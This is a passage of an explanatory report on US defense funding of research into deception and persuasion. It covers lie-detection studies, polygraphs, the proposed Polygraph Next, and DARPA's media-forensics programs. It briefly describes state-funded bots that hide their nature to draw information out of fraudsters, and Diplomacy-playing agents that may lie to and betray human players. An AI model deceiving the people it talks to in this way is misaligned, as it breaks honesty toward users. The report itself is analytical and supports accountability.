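# Defense funding of research on machine deception and persuasion, and how that research should be governed

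## Who funds this research, and what counts as deception or persuasion

Since the Second World War, defense and intelligence agencies, especially in the United States, have paid researchers to study how people change their minds and how a listener can tell when someone is lying. More recently, they have paid for software that looks for deceit in conversations, flags forged videos, tracks propaganda campaigns, keeps scammers talking, or negotiates with human players in a board game and then betrays them.

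Defense funding for this research is small by military standards, and universities do much of the work. But the research is contentious because armed forces that pay to study persuasion also practise it. Critics fear that the results will help governments automate propaganda. Defenders answer that hostile states already run such campaigns and that guarding against these methods requires studying them. Who is right depends on what particular programs set out to do and what they built. It also depends on the kind of research, since people use "deception research" for projects with nearly opposite purposes.

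### Lies, deception and persuasion

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that the listener will believe it. This is close to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether it is true, so an officer who sincerely reports an enemy weapon that does not exist is wrong but has not lied. A statement can also be a lie even if nobody believes it.

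Deception means intentionally causing or trying to cause a false belief. It is broader than lying because it doesn't require a statement. For example, a person can deceive by wearing a police uniform, or by packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Many philosophers treat "deceive" as a success verb, meaning that deception occurs only if someone forms a false belief. Here the term also covers failed attempts, so a sponsor who pays for a machine designed to fool people has funded deception research even if the machine fails.

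Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, honest or not. Manipulation is harder to define. Philosophers usually place it between rational persuasion and coercion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports no agreement on what guilt trips, gaslighting and nagging have in common. Some accounts emphasize influence that bypasses reason, others trickery, and others pressure. A workable definition is influence that gets around or wears down a person's judgment without force. Because the word usually implies a moral judgment and has no agreed test, it is a poor standard for assessing a research program. With deception, one can at least ask which false belief someone was trying to produce.

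An influence operation is an organized effort, often by a state, to shift what a chosen audience believes or does. The definition includes honest campaigns, such as accurate leaflets telling civilians where to find food. The US military calls its own influence work on foreign audiences Military Information Support Operations (MISO), formerly psychological operations. An operation is automated when software chooses the audience, writes the messages or holds the conversations, with little human work per message.

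An ordinary statement can fit one of these categories without fitting the others. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call such a misleading truth a palter. Mary has not lied, but she has tried to deceive John, and a fact-checker who tested her sentence would pass it. An advertisement that gives a car's true price and fuel consumption is persuasion without deception, though the advertiser's choice of which facts to print might still be manipulative.

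A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand makes no statement and so cannot be lying, but the bet is an attempt to deceive. In Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, a player who promises support while planning an attack does lie. Everyone has agreed to a game that allows this, which matters to whether the lie is wrong, but it is still a lie. A negotiator who falsely says "That is the highest I can go" is a disputed case. If both sides hear the line as routine, the speaker arguably does not intend anyone to believe it.

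The case closest to military practice is a news story that is accurate in every sentence but has a hidden sponsor. If the sponsor has built a website that poses as an independent local newspaper, readers form a false belief about who is addressing them, which is deception by disguise. If the sponsor merely leaves its name off, some philosophers would call this deception because it keeps readers from a true belief, while others would say it leaves them ignorant rather than mistaken. On the definition used here, the omission is deceptive if the sponsor left its name off so that readers would take the story for independent reporting. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, equate manipulation with hidden influence, so on their view the story could be manipulative even if nobody forms a false belief.

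The definitions are harder to apply to software because they refer to belief and intention. When an operator writes a false message and a program delivers it, the operator is lying through the program. When the program composes the message, one can call it deceptive if it contradicts the program's recorded plan, or if the designers built the program to produce a false belief. Neither condition requires a view on whether machines have minds. A Diplomacy program meets the first condition if it has already chosen to attack Austria and then promises Austria peace.

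### Three meanings of "machine deception research"

Some of this research develops tools for judging whether people can be trusted. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, describes in *TRUST* a program that sought tools for assessing whom to trust, even under stress or deception. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), IARPA's older military counterpart, planned something similar. Its budget request to Congress, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), proposed reducing the human role in "determining trustworthiness and intent" during interviews and vetting. The $24.1 million request also covered software accreditation and restoring movement to patients with nervous-system injuries.

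Other projects build tools to detect machine-made deception. DARPA's Media Forensics program (MediFor) looked for manipulated images and video. DARPA's *SemaFor* describes its successor, which also covered text and audio and tried to determine where a forgery came from and whether someone made it for a malicious purpose. DARPA's *Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking* (INCAS) describes a related program that targeted influence campaigns rather than forgeries, so it also covered true messages and human authors.

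Some of the funded research concerns machines that themselves deceive. Under Active Social Engineering Defense (ASED), DARPA wanted bots that would stand between a user and a fraudster, engage the fraudster and investigate. The University of Maryland, which received some of the funding, describes the core task as automatically eliciting information from a malicious adversary, which a bot could hardly do if it disclosed that it was a bot. SHADE (Stabilizing Hostilities through Arbitration and Diplomatic Engagement) paid for software agents that play the board game Diplomacy.

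A program's name is a poor guide to which of these categories a project belongs to. Maryland researchers used ASED money, meant for catching online fraudsters, to collect and label lies that people told one another in the game Diplomacy. The same principal investigator, Jordan Boyd-Graber, then led a SHADE team that built agents to play it.

Sponsors and researchers can also describe the same program differently. DARPA's *SHADE* (2021), a solicitation notice, or public call for proposals, sought technologies to "inform improved strategic decision-making, collaboration, and deception". Read literally, this makes better deception one of the goals. *ALLAN*, the University of Maryland team's project page, gives the aim as identifying and addressing the complications that deception brings to a negotiation. *Military researchers to use gaming concepts and artificial intelligence* (2021), a report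 in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, listed decision aids for diplomats and systems for weighing untrustworthy sources among the expected benefits. One loosely constructed sentence in a notice is weak evidence of intent, but bidders do have to write proposals that respond to the notice.

### The funders

DARPA is part of the Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Its program managers each run time-limited programs, and universities and companies do the research. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the Army Research Office and the Office of Naval Research fund more basic work, much of it through grants to university scientists. Many of the specialists in military information support operations (MISO) serve under Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which can develop or buy technology for them. IARPA is outside the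 Defense Department, under the Director of National Intelligence, and serves intelligence agencies.

The main publicly known British counterpart is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research body. NATO members pool research through the alliance's Science and Technology Organization. Allied governments also sponsor the NATO-accredited Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, which is outside the alliance's command structure. The American public record is fuller than the British or NATO ones, largely because Congress requires line-by-line budget requests.

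### From solicitation to user

A program usually starts with a meeting for possible bidders. IARPA held one for TRUST in December 2009, published the solicitation in February 2010 and took proposals until 12 May. DARPA held one for INCAS in October 2020. Officials briefed bidders on security, research with human subjects and contracts before the program manager presented the science, according to the agenda in Kettler's *INfluence Campaign Awareness & Sensemaking (INCAS)* (2020). Ten months later, DARPA (2021) named five teams for INCAS.

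SHADE moved faster, with DARPA posting the notice on 6 October 2021 and closing the call on 4 November. Bidders had eight pages to make their case. The agency capped each award at $1 million, covering a first phase and an optional second one. The option matters for oversight because it lets the agency end a project by declining to continue. Seven teams took part over 18 months, according to Cunningham's *Game Night*, an article from the Texas computing center that hosted the work. If all seven held awards on those terms, the teams cost at most $7 million. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists a further order for "program support", which DARPA gave to the University of Maryland without competition. The order grew from $1.09 million to $1.65 million.

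The legal form of an award varies. In a 2026 call on another subject, DARPA offered procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and "other transactions", which are flexible agreements outside the ordinary purchasing rules. SHADE used other transactions.

When a program ends, someone has to take up the results, a step officials call transition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* lists DARPA's effectiveness at transition among the issues for Congress to consider. DARPA's *Furthering Deepfake Defenses* (2025) announced an agreement with a nonprofit research institute to continue SemaFor's detection work. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* reported that the agency also hired Aptima, the company that had led the program's testing, to find commercial markets for the tools.

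### Research money and purchase money

The Defense Department classifies its research and development spending by type of work, and the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2022) gives the official definitions. Basic research (code 6.1) seeks knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". Applied research (6.2) explores how to meet a recognized need and determines whether a solution is feasible. Advanced technology development (6.3) combines components into prototypes and tests them in the field or in simulation. Codes 6.4 and 6.5 cover realistic trials and engineering for production, and 6.7 covers upgrades to systems already in service or approved for production.

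Most defense research and development money goes to the later stages. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives a total of $143.7 billion for fiscal year 2025, of which the first three codes received $18.9 billion. ASED, an applied research program, had $15.5 million in fiscal year 2019.

A 6.1 (basic research) label does not prove that nobody had a use in mind. DARPA invited "basic research concepts" for SHADE, then paid for them through agreements for prototypes.

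When a command buys a tool, it pays for something that already works, or that a vendor promises will work, so the purchase is good evidence that somebody meant to use it. A research award is evidence that an agency wanted to know whether something was possible. By the official definition, even projects at 6.3 "do not necessarily lead to subsequent development or procurement phases". The distinction is less clear for software, because since its fiscal year 2021 budget request the department has had a code, 6.8, for software pilot programs, which can pay for development, testing and procurement together.

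### The main programs

Officials presented another DARPA program, *Social Media in Strategic Communication* (SMISC), as a way to spot deception campaigns and answer them with truthful information. A further DARPA program, *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* (FACT), concerns people who trust a chatbot too readily.

| Program | Sponsor | Years | Stated aim | Public budget |
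|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST | IARPA | Solicitation 2010 | Assess who is trustworthy, even under stress or deception | No figure on program page |
| SMISC | DARPA | Early 2010s; complete | Identify deception campaigns on social media and counter them with truthful information | No figure on program page |
| MediFor | DARPA | From 2016 | Detect manipulated images and video | $19.1m in FY2017; $28.9m in FY2018; $23.0m requested for FY2019 |
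| ASED | DARPA | Funded by FY2018 | Detect, disrupt and investigate social engineering attacks with bots | $10.0m in FY2018; $15.5m in FY2019; $13.0m requested for FY2020 |
| SemaFor | DARPA | From 2020 | Detect, attribute and characterize falsified media | Three known contracts, $34.8m together |
| INCAS | DARPA | Teams named 2021; complete | Help analysts detect and track foreign influence campaigns | Two known contracts, $10.8m together |
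| SHADE | DARPA | Solicitation 2021; ran 18 months | Negotiation agents for settings with many parties | Up to $1m per award, plus a $1.65m support order |
| FACT | DARPA | 2023 or later | Slow down human-AI dialogue to prevent over-trust | No figure on program page |

The figures in the budget column are partial. The SemaFor sum comes from contracts reported by Military & Aerospace Electronics, and the INCAS sum from the same outlet's *USC intelligence experts join Protagonist in DARPA INCAS project*. The INCAS sum covers only two of the five teams, so the program certainly cost more. The aims are given in the sponsors' own public wording, which is nearly all defensive apart from the SHADE notice.

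Classified work is missing altogether. The account that funds DARPA also includes classified funding, and an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* counts classified research under code 6.7, together with upgrades to weapons and other systems already in the field. If an agency secretly funded machines that persuade or deceive, an outsider could not identify the program from those totals.

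## Machines that judge whether a person is lying

People are poor at telling lies from true statements. In experiments they are right about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *Detecting Deception in the Military Infosphere* (Burgoon, Nunamaker and colleagues, 2007) uses that estimate as the baseline to improve on. It is the final report of a project that the Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded from July 2001 to October 2006. The University of Arizona led the work, with Florida State University, Michigan State University and the Air Force Institute of Technology.

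The project arose from a practical worry. At the institute, a "red team" simulating an attacker had posed as a systems administrator and e-mailed base employees to ask for their login names and passwords, which many of them sent.

### Lying as a two-way exchange

The project rested on interpersonal deception theory, which Judee Burgoon had developed with David Buller. In most earlier experiments, students told short, harmless lies to a recorder, and other people later judged the recordings. According to the theory, these experiments leave out the listener, who matters a great deal. A liar in conversation has to keep the story straight, control gestures and appear honest at the same time. Burgoon and colleagues imagine a detainee who tells a border agent that he knew nothing about the weapons in the false bottom of the truck. He crosses his arms to stop himself fidgeting and holds the agent's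 gaze. Some behavior, such as blushing, is beyond his control. The agent may become suspicious and show it, and the detainee may notice and adjust.

If the theory is right, the signs of lying change during a conversation, so a detector built on a fixed list of signs could become outdated within a single interview.

The team ran 27 experiments with 3,380 subjects. In the Desert Survival task, pairs exchanged messages about how to rank items for survival, and some participants argued for a bogus ranking. In a mock theft, participants playing thieves took a wallet and then denied it to an interviewer face to face, by voice or by text chat. In a wargame called StrikeCom, one player secretly steered teammates away from the enemy camps. The researchers also collected real material, including witness and suspect statements from two air bases and e-mails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed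 in a fraud scandal.

### From behavior to a verdict

Agent99, the project's set of software tools, turned this material into numbers. For text, a parser labelled each word's part of speech, and the software computed measures such as average sentence length and lexical diversity (different words divided by total words). It also used a dictionary of more than 8,000 words to score how pleasant, active or vivid the vocabulary was. For voice, the measures included pitch, loudness, pauses and the delay before an answer. For video, the software tracked the head and each hand as a moving blob and recorded positions, angles and distances.

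These numbers went into a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. The Enron classifier was a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests, and none of these tests required understanding the message. If an e-mail scored below a tiny threshold for extremely pleasant words, the tree immediately put it in one group. Otherwise it checked whether the sentences averaged more than 34.5 words, whether there were more than eight verbs, how often the word "you" appeared, and whether the writer used the passive voice.

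The tree correctly sorted 48 of 58 e-mails (83%) by whether they went only to people implicated in the fraud or also to outsiders. People implicated in the fraud wrote all of the e-mails, and nobody had labelled them as true or false. People write differently to close associates whether or not they are lying.

The other results came from smaller samples, even though the claims were larger. A classifier trained on many measures from few people can fit chance patterns in the sample, so the useful figure is its accuracy on cases it was not trained on.

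| Material | Sample | Liars / truth-tellers classified correctly | On cases left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert Survival messages, first experiment | 30 pairs | 94% / 79% | 88% / 64% |
| Desert Survival messages, second experiment | 26 pairs | 85% / 85% | 77% / 85% |
| Voice in the mock theft, best questions | 33 interviews | 100% / 100% | Not tested |
| Movement in the mock theft, 16 measures | 38 interviews | 100% / 100% | 100% / 94% |
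| Movement in the mock theft, 5 measures | Model built on 9 interviews | Not given | 67% / 67% |

The researchers built the 16-measure movement model from data on 38 people and checked it by leaving out one person at a time. If they had already chosen the 16 measures using data from all 38, that check would overstate the model's accuracy. When they built a separate model from nine randomly chosen interviews and applied it to the others, it classified only two-thirds of each group correctly. Burgoon and colleagues urge caution about the voice and movement results because the samples were small, and they say nobody had cross-validated the voice models.

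They are less careful in the summary at the front of the report, which gives laboratory accuracies for language "as high as 88% for deceivers and 91% for truthtellers". These figures seem to come from two different models. The 88% matches the first Desert Survival model, which classified more than a third of the truth-tellers as liars. The 91% matches a model of the face-to-face theft interviews, which correctly identified only 65% of the liars. When the team fitted one model to the language from all three versions of the theft interview, it correctly identified 57% of the liars and 68% of the innocent.

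The summary also claims 90% accuracy for both groups in the field. But in the study of police statements, the statistical methods were better at recognizing truth and the machine-learning methods were better at recognizing lies, so the two 90% figures appear to come from different classifiers. One method correctly classified 90% of the truthful statements but only 59% of the deceptive ones. With a second sample of truthful statements, the four methods had overall accuracies between 67% and 74%, which is still better than 54%, but by less than the summary suggests.

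### Cues that change direction

A deeper problem is that the same cue could mean opposite things in different tasks. In the Desert Survival task, liars wrote more than truth-tellers, apparently to make a bogus ranking credible, and sounded less certain. In the mock theft, liars said less than truth-tellers and sounded more certain. Burgoon and colleagues suggested that simpler language might be a more reliable sign of lying, since liars used it in both tasks. But in a third experiment, a set of interviews, liars used longer words and more complicated sentences.

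The results even depended on the software. The researchers ran two text-analysis programs on the police statements. One found more words about sights, sounds and other sensations in the truthful statements, and the other found more in the deceptive ones.

Interpersonal deception theory is consistent with all this, because it holds that liars adapt to the task in hand. But because it allows for both longer and shorter lies, it gives anyone building a detector little help in judging the next suspect. Timing is also a problem, since in the interview experiment many cues separated liars from truth-tellers early on and almost none did later.

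In the mock theft, a model that combined several kinds of cue had some success identifying the thieves during the opening questions about school, which everyone was supposed to answer truthfully. The researchers thought the intention to deceive was already affecting behavior, and they may have been right. But if neither group had lied yet, the model was detecting something other than a lie, and an innocent person with a reason to be nervous might show much the same cues.

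The instability of these cues also limits what a propagandist could take from the project. Software that writes false messages could in principle avoid telltale wording, but it can't rely on a list of cues that reverse between the desert scenario and the stolen-wallet scenario.

The team also took its cameras to the border crossing at Nogales, Arizona. It gathered 33 interviews with travelers held for further questioning and asked for their consent only afterward. An overhead camera covered the line of pedestrians, who were not yet answering questions. The researchers reasoned that someone with hostile intent might look agitated or, more likely, over-controlled. Those signs include both fidgeting and standing still, so it is hard to see how they would separate hostile travelers from innocent ones.

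Burgoon and colleagues wanted Agent99 to flag messages for a person to examine and judge. They call it "unrealistic and infeasible" to expect artificial intelligence to make up fully for human misjudgment. Others took up two parts of the suite: a training course, which had improved trainees' judgments in tests, and a program for annotating video.

### What 90% accuracy means in practice

About half of the people in these samples were lying. In the mock theft, 20 of the 33 voice interviews were with thieves, and the police study matched 41 deceptive statements with 41 truthful ones. In a security office that vets its own staff, hardly anyone is hiding anything serious, so a test with the same error rates would be wrong about a larger share of the people it flags as liars.

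Suppose an agency screens 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are lying, with a test that correctly classifies 90% of liars and 90% of truth-tellers. The test flags 9 of the 10 liars and 999 of the 9,990 truth-tellers, so 999 of the 1,008 people it flags told the truth.

Recall, the share of liars whom the test flags, is 90%. Precision, the share of flagged people who are in fact lying, is 9 out of 1,008, or about 0.9%. In general, with a base rate *b* (the share of people who are lying), a recall *r* and a false-alarm rate *f*:

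precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

With *b* = 0.001, false alarms far outnumber correct ones. For an alarm to be right even half the time, the test could flag only 9 of the 9,990 truth-tellers, a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. Overall accuracy is no guide here, because a machine that cleared everyone would be 99.9% accurate.

The same test is far more useful when the police have ten suspects for a theft that one of them certainly committed. About half of the test's alarms are then correct, because the base rate has risen from one in a thousand to one in ten.

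Testing the flagged employees again helps less than one might hope. If the two tests' mistakes were independent, about 8 liars and 100 truth-tellers would fail both. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since a person whose heart races at an accusation will probably react the same way next time.

A defender of screening can answer that the test has cut the search from 10,000 people to about 1,000, and that investigators can examine those who remain. That is reasonable if the follow-up is cheap and discreet and flagged employees keep their jobs in the meantime, but not if being flagged stalls their careers. The test also misses one of the ten liars, who returns to work with a clean result.

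### TRUST and the person doing the trusting

When IARPA was planning its TRUST program, the program's manager, Adam Russell, put "detecting deception" at the top of a list of subjects that bidders should not propose. In *TRUST Proposers' Day Briefing*, he said that people can learn to beat the existing methods, and that few studies had tested predictions made in advance, instead of working backwards from known cases. He added that many tools, such as brain scanning, need a willing subject in ideal conditions. Russell also thought that the focus on deception might be holding back other ways to find and keep trustworthy people.

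The briefing summarizes how often various methods had been right:

| Method | Studies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople judging friends, partners, other adults or children | 101 | 55% |
| Professionals judging adults or children | 38 | 56% |
| Polygraph, comparison questions | 13 | 75% |
| Polygraph, guilty knowledge | 8 | 85% |

In a comparison-question test, the examiner compares a person's reactions to questions about the matter under investigation with their reactions to other uncomfortable questions. In a guilty-knowledge test, the examiner presents several possible details of a crime and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one, which only the culprit should recognize. The guilty-knowledge test has the best score, but Russell notes that its protocol reflects very uncommon conditions. An agency vetting a job applicant usually has no crime or secret detail to ask about.

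Russell proposed instead that TRUST take measurements from the person deciding whether to trust (the "Self") and use them to predict what the partner (the "Other") would do. People may pick up something about a partner's intentions without being able to put it into words, and their heart rate, brain activity or behavior may carry that information.

The plan covered five years in three phases. Teams first had to design realistic situations that tested trust, with stress, stakes and participants from different cultures, and to predict signals that would appear in at least 80% of participants. Next they would put sensors on both people and search the recordings for patterns. They would then measure only the Self and predict what the Other would do. In the last phase, a government team would test the best sensors in practical settings.

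A public contest called INSTINCT tested whether algorithms could predict from one person's signals whether a partner would keep a promise. According to AFCEA's *IARPA Names Winner of Trust Research Challenge*, 39 entrants spent 70 days writing algorithms, and seven beat a baseline that IARPA had set. Troy Lau and Scott Kuzdeba of the defense company BAE Systems won $25,000 for an algorithm that used heart rate and reaction time and increased accurate predictions by 15%.

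The evaluation used new data, so the result is stronger evidence than most of the Air Force figures, but it is still modest. AFCEA does not give the baseline. If it was 60%, a 15% gain would mean 69%. Thirty-two of the 39 entrants did not beat the baseline.

One advantage of the method in Measuring the Self is that the sensors are on the interviewer, so a liar cannot distort the readings by holding his breath or biting his tongue. But a charming liar who puts the interviewer at ease may also calm the interviewer's pulse. The interviewer might also react to an unfamiliar accent or face, and the machine's measurements would then reflect prejudice.

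### The polygraph and its users

The polygraph records blood pressure, pulse, breathing and sweat while an examiner asks questions. David Lykken, a psychologist who spent much of his career criticizing it, argued that no set of bodily responses is unique to lying. The Federation of American Scientists' *David Lykken and the Polygraph* recounts that he still saw a use for it in investigating particular incidents, where a reaction may reveal guilty knowledge.

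The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the main scientific advisory body in the United States, compared the polygraph with alternatives, including measures of brain activity, observation of demeanor, background checks, and questionnaires. The reviewers concluded that the polygraph does better than chance, but is far from perfect, when the questions concern a specific incident, and that it is too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening employees. Much of the difference arises because so few of the employees screened are hiding a serious offense that most of those who fail the test would be innocent.

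JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense, came to a similar view. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) describes a JASON study that found the polygraph performs well above chance on specific incidents but is not useful for screening or remote use. The group also looked at radar, thermal imaging, eye tracking and lasers that measure heartbeats, and found most unproven as lie detectors and none mature. It called voice stress analysis "useless". The scientists remarked that a cardboard box covered in aluminum foil would be cheaper and might still make people more truthful if they believed it was a lie detector.

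The joke comes close to polygraph users' best argument, which is that the machine doesn't need to detect lies if it gets people to talk. Most examinations pass without incident, but when the chart shows a reaction, the examiner asks about it, and many people then volunteer damaging information. In 2010 and 2011, Defense Department tests, the large majority of them for screening, produced 3,903 admissions of misconduct, ranging from security violations to crimes, according to a department study reported by the Federation of American Scientists. In Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs* (2026), Dan Meyer defended the practice less enthusiastically: "It's the only tool that we've got and it's the one we use."

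Admissions are evidence of usefulness that accuracy studies miss. But a count of admissions doesn't show how many an ordinary interview would have produced, or how many serious offenders kept quiet and passed. It also combines minor admissions with serious ones. A commentary in Defense One (2025) describes strong applicants who, once an examiner mentioned an anomaly, brought up minor security infractions or drug use from decades earlier. None of this would have disqualified them, but it changed how much officials trusted them. In other cases, agencies halted clearances because someone reacted strongly to a question, although nobody ever documented any wrongdoing.

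By April 2025 the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department were also using polygraphs to look for employees who had talked to the press, Michigan Public (2025) reported. A Homeland Security spokeswoman said the department "can, should, and will polygraph personnel". The polygraph works best when the questions concern a specific incident, as they do in a leak inquiry. But if investigators test a large staff to find one source, the base rate falls back toward that of routine screening.

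### The Pentagon's plan for a new polygraph

Military researchers have long wanted a lie detector that works at a distance. The Intercept (2015) described an Army project called RED-FLAG, whose 2009 patent drawing showed how equipment hidden in another room could monitor the pores of an unsuspecting person. The project never got beyond development. In 2023 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, chose two companies to build prototypes. Presage Technologies reads heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and Altec Research tracks head movement, skin temperature and pore activity.

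The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people for security clearances, has requested $6.42 million for 2027 and $30.3 million over five years for a program called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*). Congress had not approved the money as of late September. It would fund "standoff sensing", which takes physical readings without attached devices, and machine-learning software to score the results. The agency would use the tools for vetting and for finding insider threats. The Pentagon still uses the existing polygraph in leak inquiries, and one of them involved tests of roughly 50 Joint Staff officers, according to a September report in The New York Times.

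*Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) cites declassified slides indicating that, as of July, the Pentagon had been preparing tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, including models that would scan speech and writing for deceptive patterns. National security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors objected that such methods lack scientific support and would compound the polygraph's errors. They also warned that the methods could violate civil liberties in a field where employees already have few.

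When Defense News put these objections to DCSA, the agency answered on 30 September that its current research does not include generative AI, large language models, the coding of facial expressions, micro-expression analysis or voice analysis, but that it would "continue to monitor" those technologies. It did not address the other models for deceptive language that had appeared in the slides, and it did not rule out standoff sensing or automated scoring, which are the core of the budget request. It also did not exclude research on eye movements. Biometric Update's *Eye movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization* found plans in the agency's 2026 budget documents to collect field data with EyeDetect, a commercial eye-tracking test, though with no new funding. In 2023, EyeDetect's maker told The Intercept that two government directives barred agencies from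 using anything but the polygraph to assess credibility, so any new tool would have needed a change in the rules at that time.

Dropping micro-expressions was sensible. These are facial expressions that last a fraction of a second and, according to the psychologist Paul Ekman, reveal concealed emotion. From 2007, the Transportation Security Administration taught airport officers to look for 94 criteria, including micro-expressions. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026) puts the program's cost at $900 million by 2013 and argues that the program led to racial profiling and that the agency rolled it out without showing that it could work.

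Academic critics of Polygraph Next doubt that better sensors would solve the problem. In MIT Technology Review interviews summarized by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Sophie van der Zee of Erasmus University said that there is "still no Pinocchio's nose" and that anyone who knows how such a test works can beat it. Marion Oswald, a law professor, expected officials to use the new machines more for their psychological effect than as a scientific tool. Judging by the 3,903 admissions, many users would accept that description and see nothing wrong with it.

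Language models, which DCSA says it has left out, are harder to evaluate than cameras. Agent99 counted words and could not tell whether a story made sense. A current model can compare an applicant's account with a file of known facts and point out contradictions, so it could exceed the accuracies of 2007. But testing it on clearance applicants would require knowing which of them had lied. And if only one applicant in a thousand lies, it would need the same very low false-alarm rate as any other test.

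The evaluation of the 2023 prototypes shows how easily a trial can miss the main question, whether the tools can detect lies. According to the Potomac Officers Club, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Maryland and Columbia University were to check that the tools met health-care standards, the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI and its requirements for accreditation and fielding. A camera could pass all of these checks by correctly measuring a pulse from across a room. Testing whether it can identify a liar would take a trial on people whose honesty the researchers can establish by other means.

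## Detecting forged media and machine-written text

Forged pictures are easier to study than human lies because researchers can make the forgeries themselves and record every change. In DARPA's Media Forensics program (MediFor), people edited photographs and videos by hand, software logged each step, and competing teams then tried to tell which files were genuine.

DARPA issued its call for proposals, *Media Forensics (MediFor)*, in September 2015, and the program ran from 2016 to 2020. According to the call, the government had once obtained imagery from its own collection systems, whose integrity it could assure, but it now also had to deal with pictures from phones and consumer cameras, which even unskilled people could alter. DARPA wanted a single platform that would detect a manipulation, describe how it was done, and help an analyst decide whether to use the picture.

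Futurism repeated a Canadian report that DARPA had spent $68 million on digital forensics in two years. That figure exceeds the $48.0 million that the budget document *Tactical Technology* lists for MediFor in fiscal years 2017 and 2018, so it presumably includes other work or other years.

### Traces of the camera, the light and the event

*Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) sorts evidence of forgery into digital, physical and semantic types. Matt Turek, a co-author, managed the successor program, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), when it began.

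The equipment and software that produce a digital file leave evidence in it. In any camera sensor, some pixels respond slightly more strongly to light than others, which leaves the same pattern in every picture the camera takes. An analyst can estimate the pattern from a set of pictures and look for it in a disputed one. If someone has pasted in part of another photograph, the pattern stops at the edge of the pasted area.

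The pattern is faint, and ordinary handling weakens it. *Source Camera Attribution of Multi-Format Devices* (2019) reports more errors on files from a MediFor challenge, some of them cropped, scaled or low-quality, than on files straight from the camera. Video files also contain data on how software encoded them, and an editing program may leave different settings from a camera's. *We Need No Pixels* (2019) describes classifiers that used only this data to look for edited videos. Image generators also leave traces, such as regular patterns in the finest detail.

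Physical evidence consists of violations of the laws of optics and geometry. Software can estimate the direction of the light from the shading on each face. If the sun is to the left of one man and to the right of the man beside him, someone has probably combined two photographs. This check doesn't work on a picture without faces or clear shadows.

Semantic evidence requires knowledge from outside the picture. If a caption dates a sunny street scene to an afternoon when weather records show a storm, the caption or the picture is wrong.

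MediFor researchers also modeled how particular people move their heads and faces when they speak. A model built from about an hour of authentic video could distinguish the real person from impersonators and deepfakes. The method is better suited to presidents than to private citizens, few of whom have an hour of suitable footage.

### What the tests found

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, ran yearly evaluations. *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)* (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2020) covers one with 25 teams, and *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2020) covers the last.

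NIST used two main measures. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen forgery a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file, so random guessing scores 0.5. The other measure is recall, the share of forgeries the detector catches, when it wrongly flags 5% of genuine files.

| Test | Files | AUC of a leading system | Forgeries caught at 5% false alarms |
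|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 2018 | 3,265 forged, 14,156 genuine | 0.83 | 47% |
| Video, 2018 | 323 forged, 713 genuine | 0.59 | 12% |
| Images, 2020 | 20,000 | 0.81 | 44% |
| Video without metadata, 2020 | At least 2,000 | 0.92 | 27% |
| Video with metadata, 2020 | At least 2,000 | 0.99 | 94% |

Image detection did not visibly improve between 2018 and 2020, although NIST changed the test set each year, so the scores are not directly comparable. Video detection did improve, especially when systems could read the metadata, the information stored alongside the picture. But platforms often rewrite or discard metadata when a user uploads a video, so the 94% result may not hold for clips from social media. Detectors also had trouble locating the edits. In a test on 117 videos, the best score for identifying the altered stretch was 0.003, on a scale where zero means no better than chance.

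NIST also let systems decline to answer. One system detected 77% of forgeries among images with social-media processing, but it answered for only 27% of the files. An analyst may still find a tool that declines uncertain cases more useful than one that always guesses.

The base rate matters, as it does for lie detectors. If 100 of the 10,000 images on a platform are forged, the leading 2020 detector catches 44 of them and wrongly flags 495 genuine images, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. If an analyst uses it on a folder of already suspect images, half of which are forged, about 90% of its alarms are correct.

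*On the Effectiveness of Image Manipulation Detection* (2023) faults earlier evaluations, including MediFor's, for neglecting performance on clean images. As stated, this seems too harsh, since the 2018 test included more than 14,000 of them. But those were unmanipulated files of known origin, while many genuine pictures online have been cropped, brightened and repeatedly compressed. A detector that mistakes these changes for forgery would raise more false alarms in use than in the test.

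### SemaFor's three tasks

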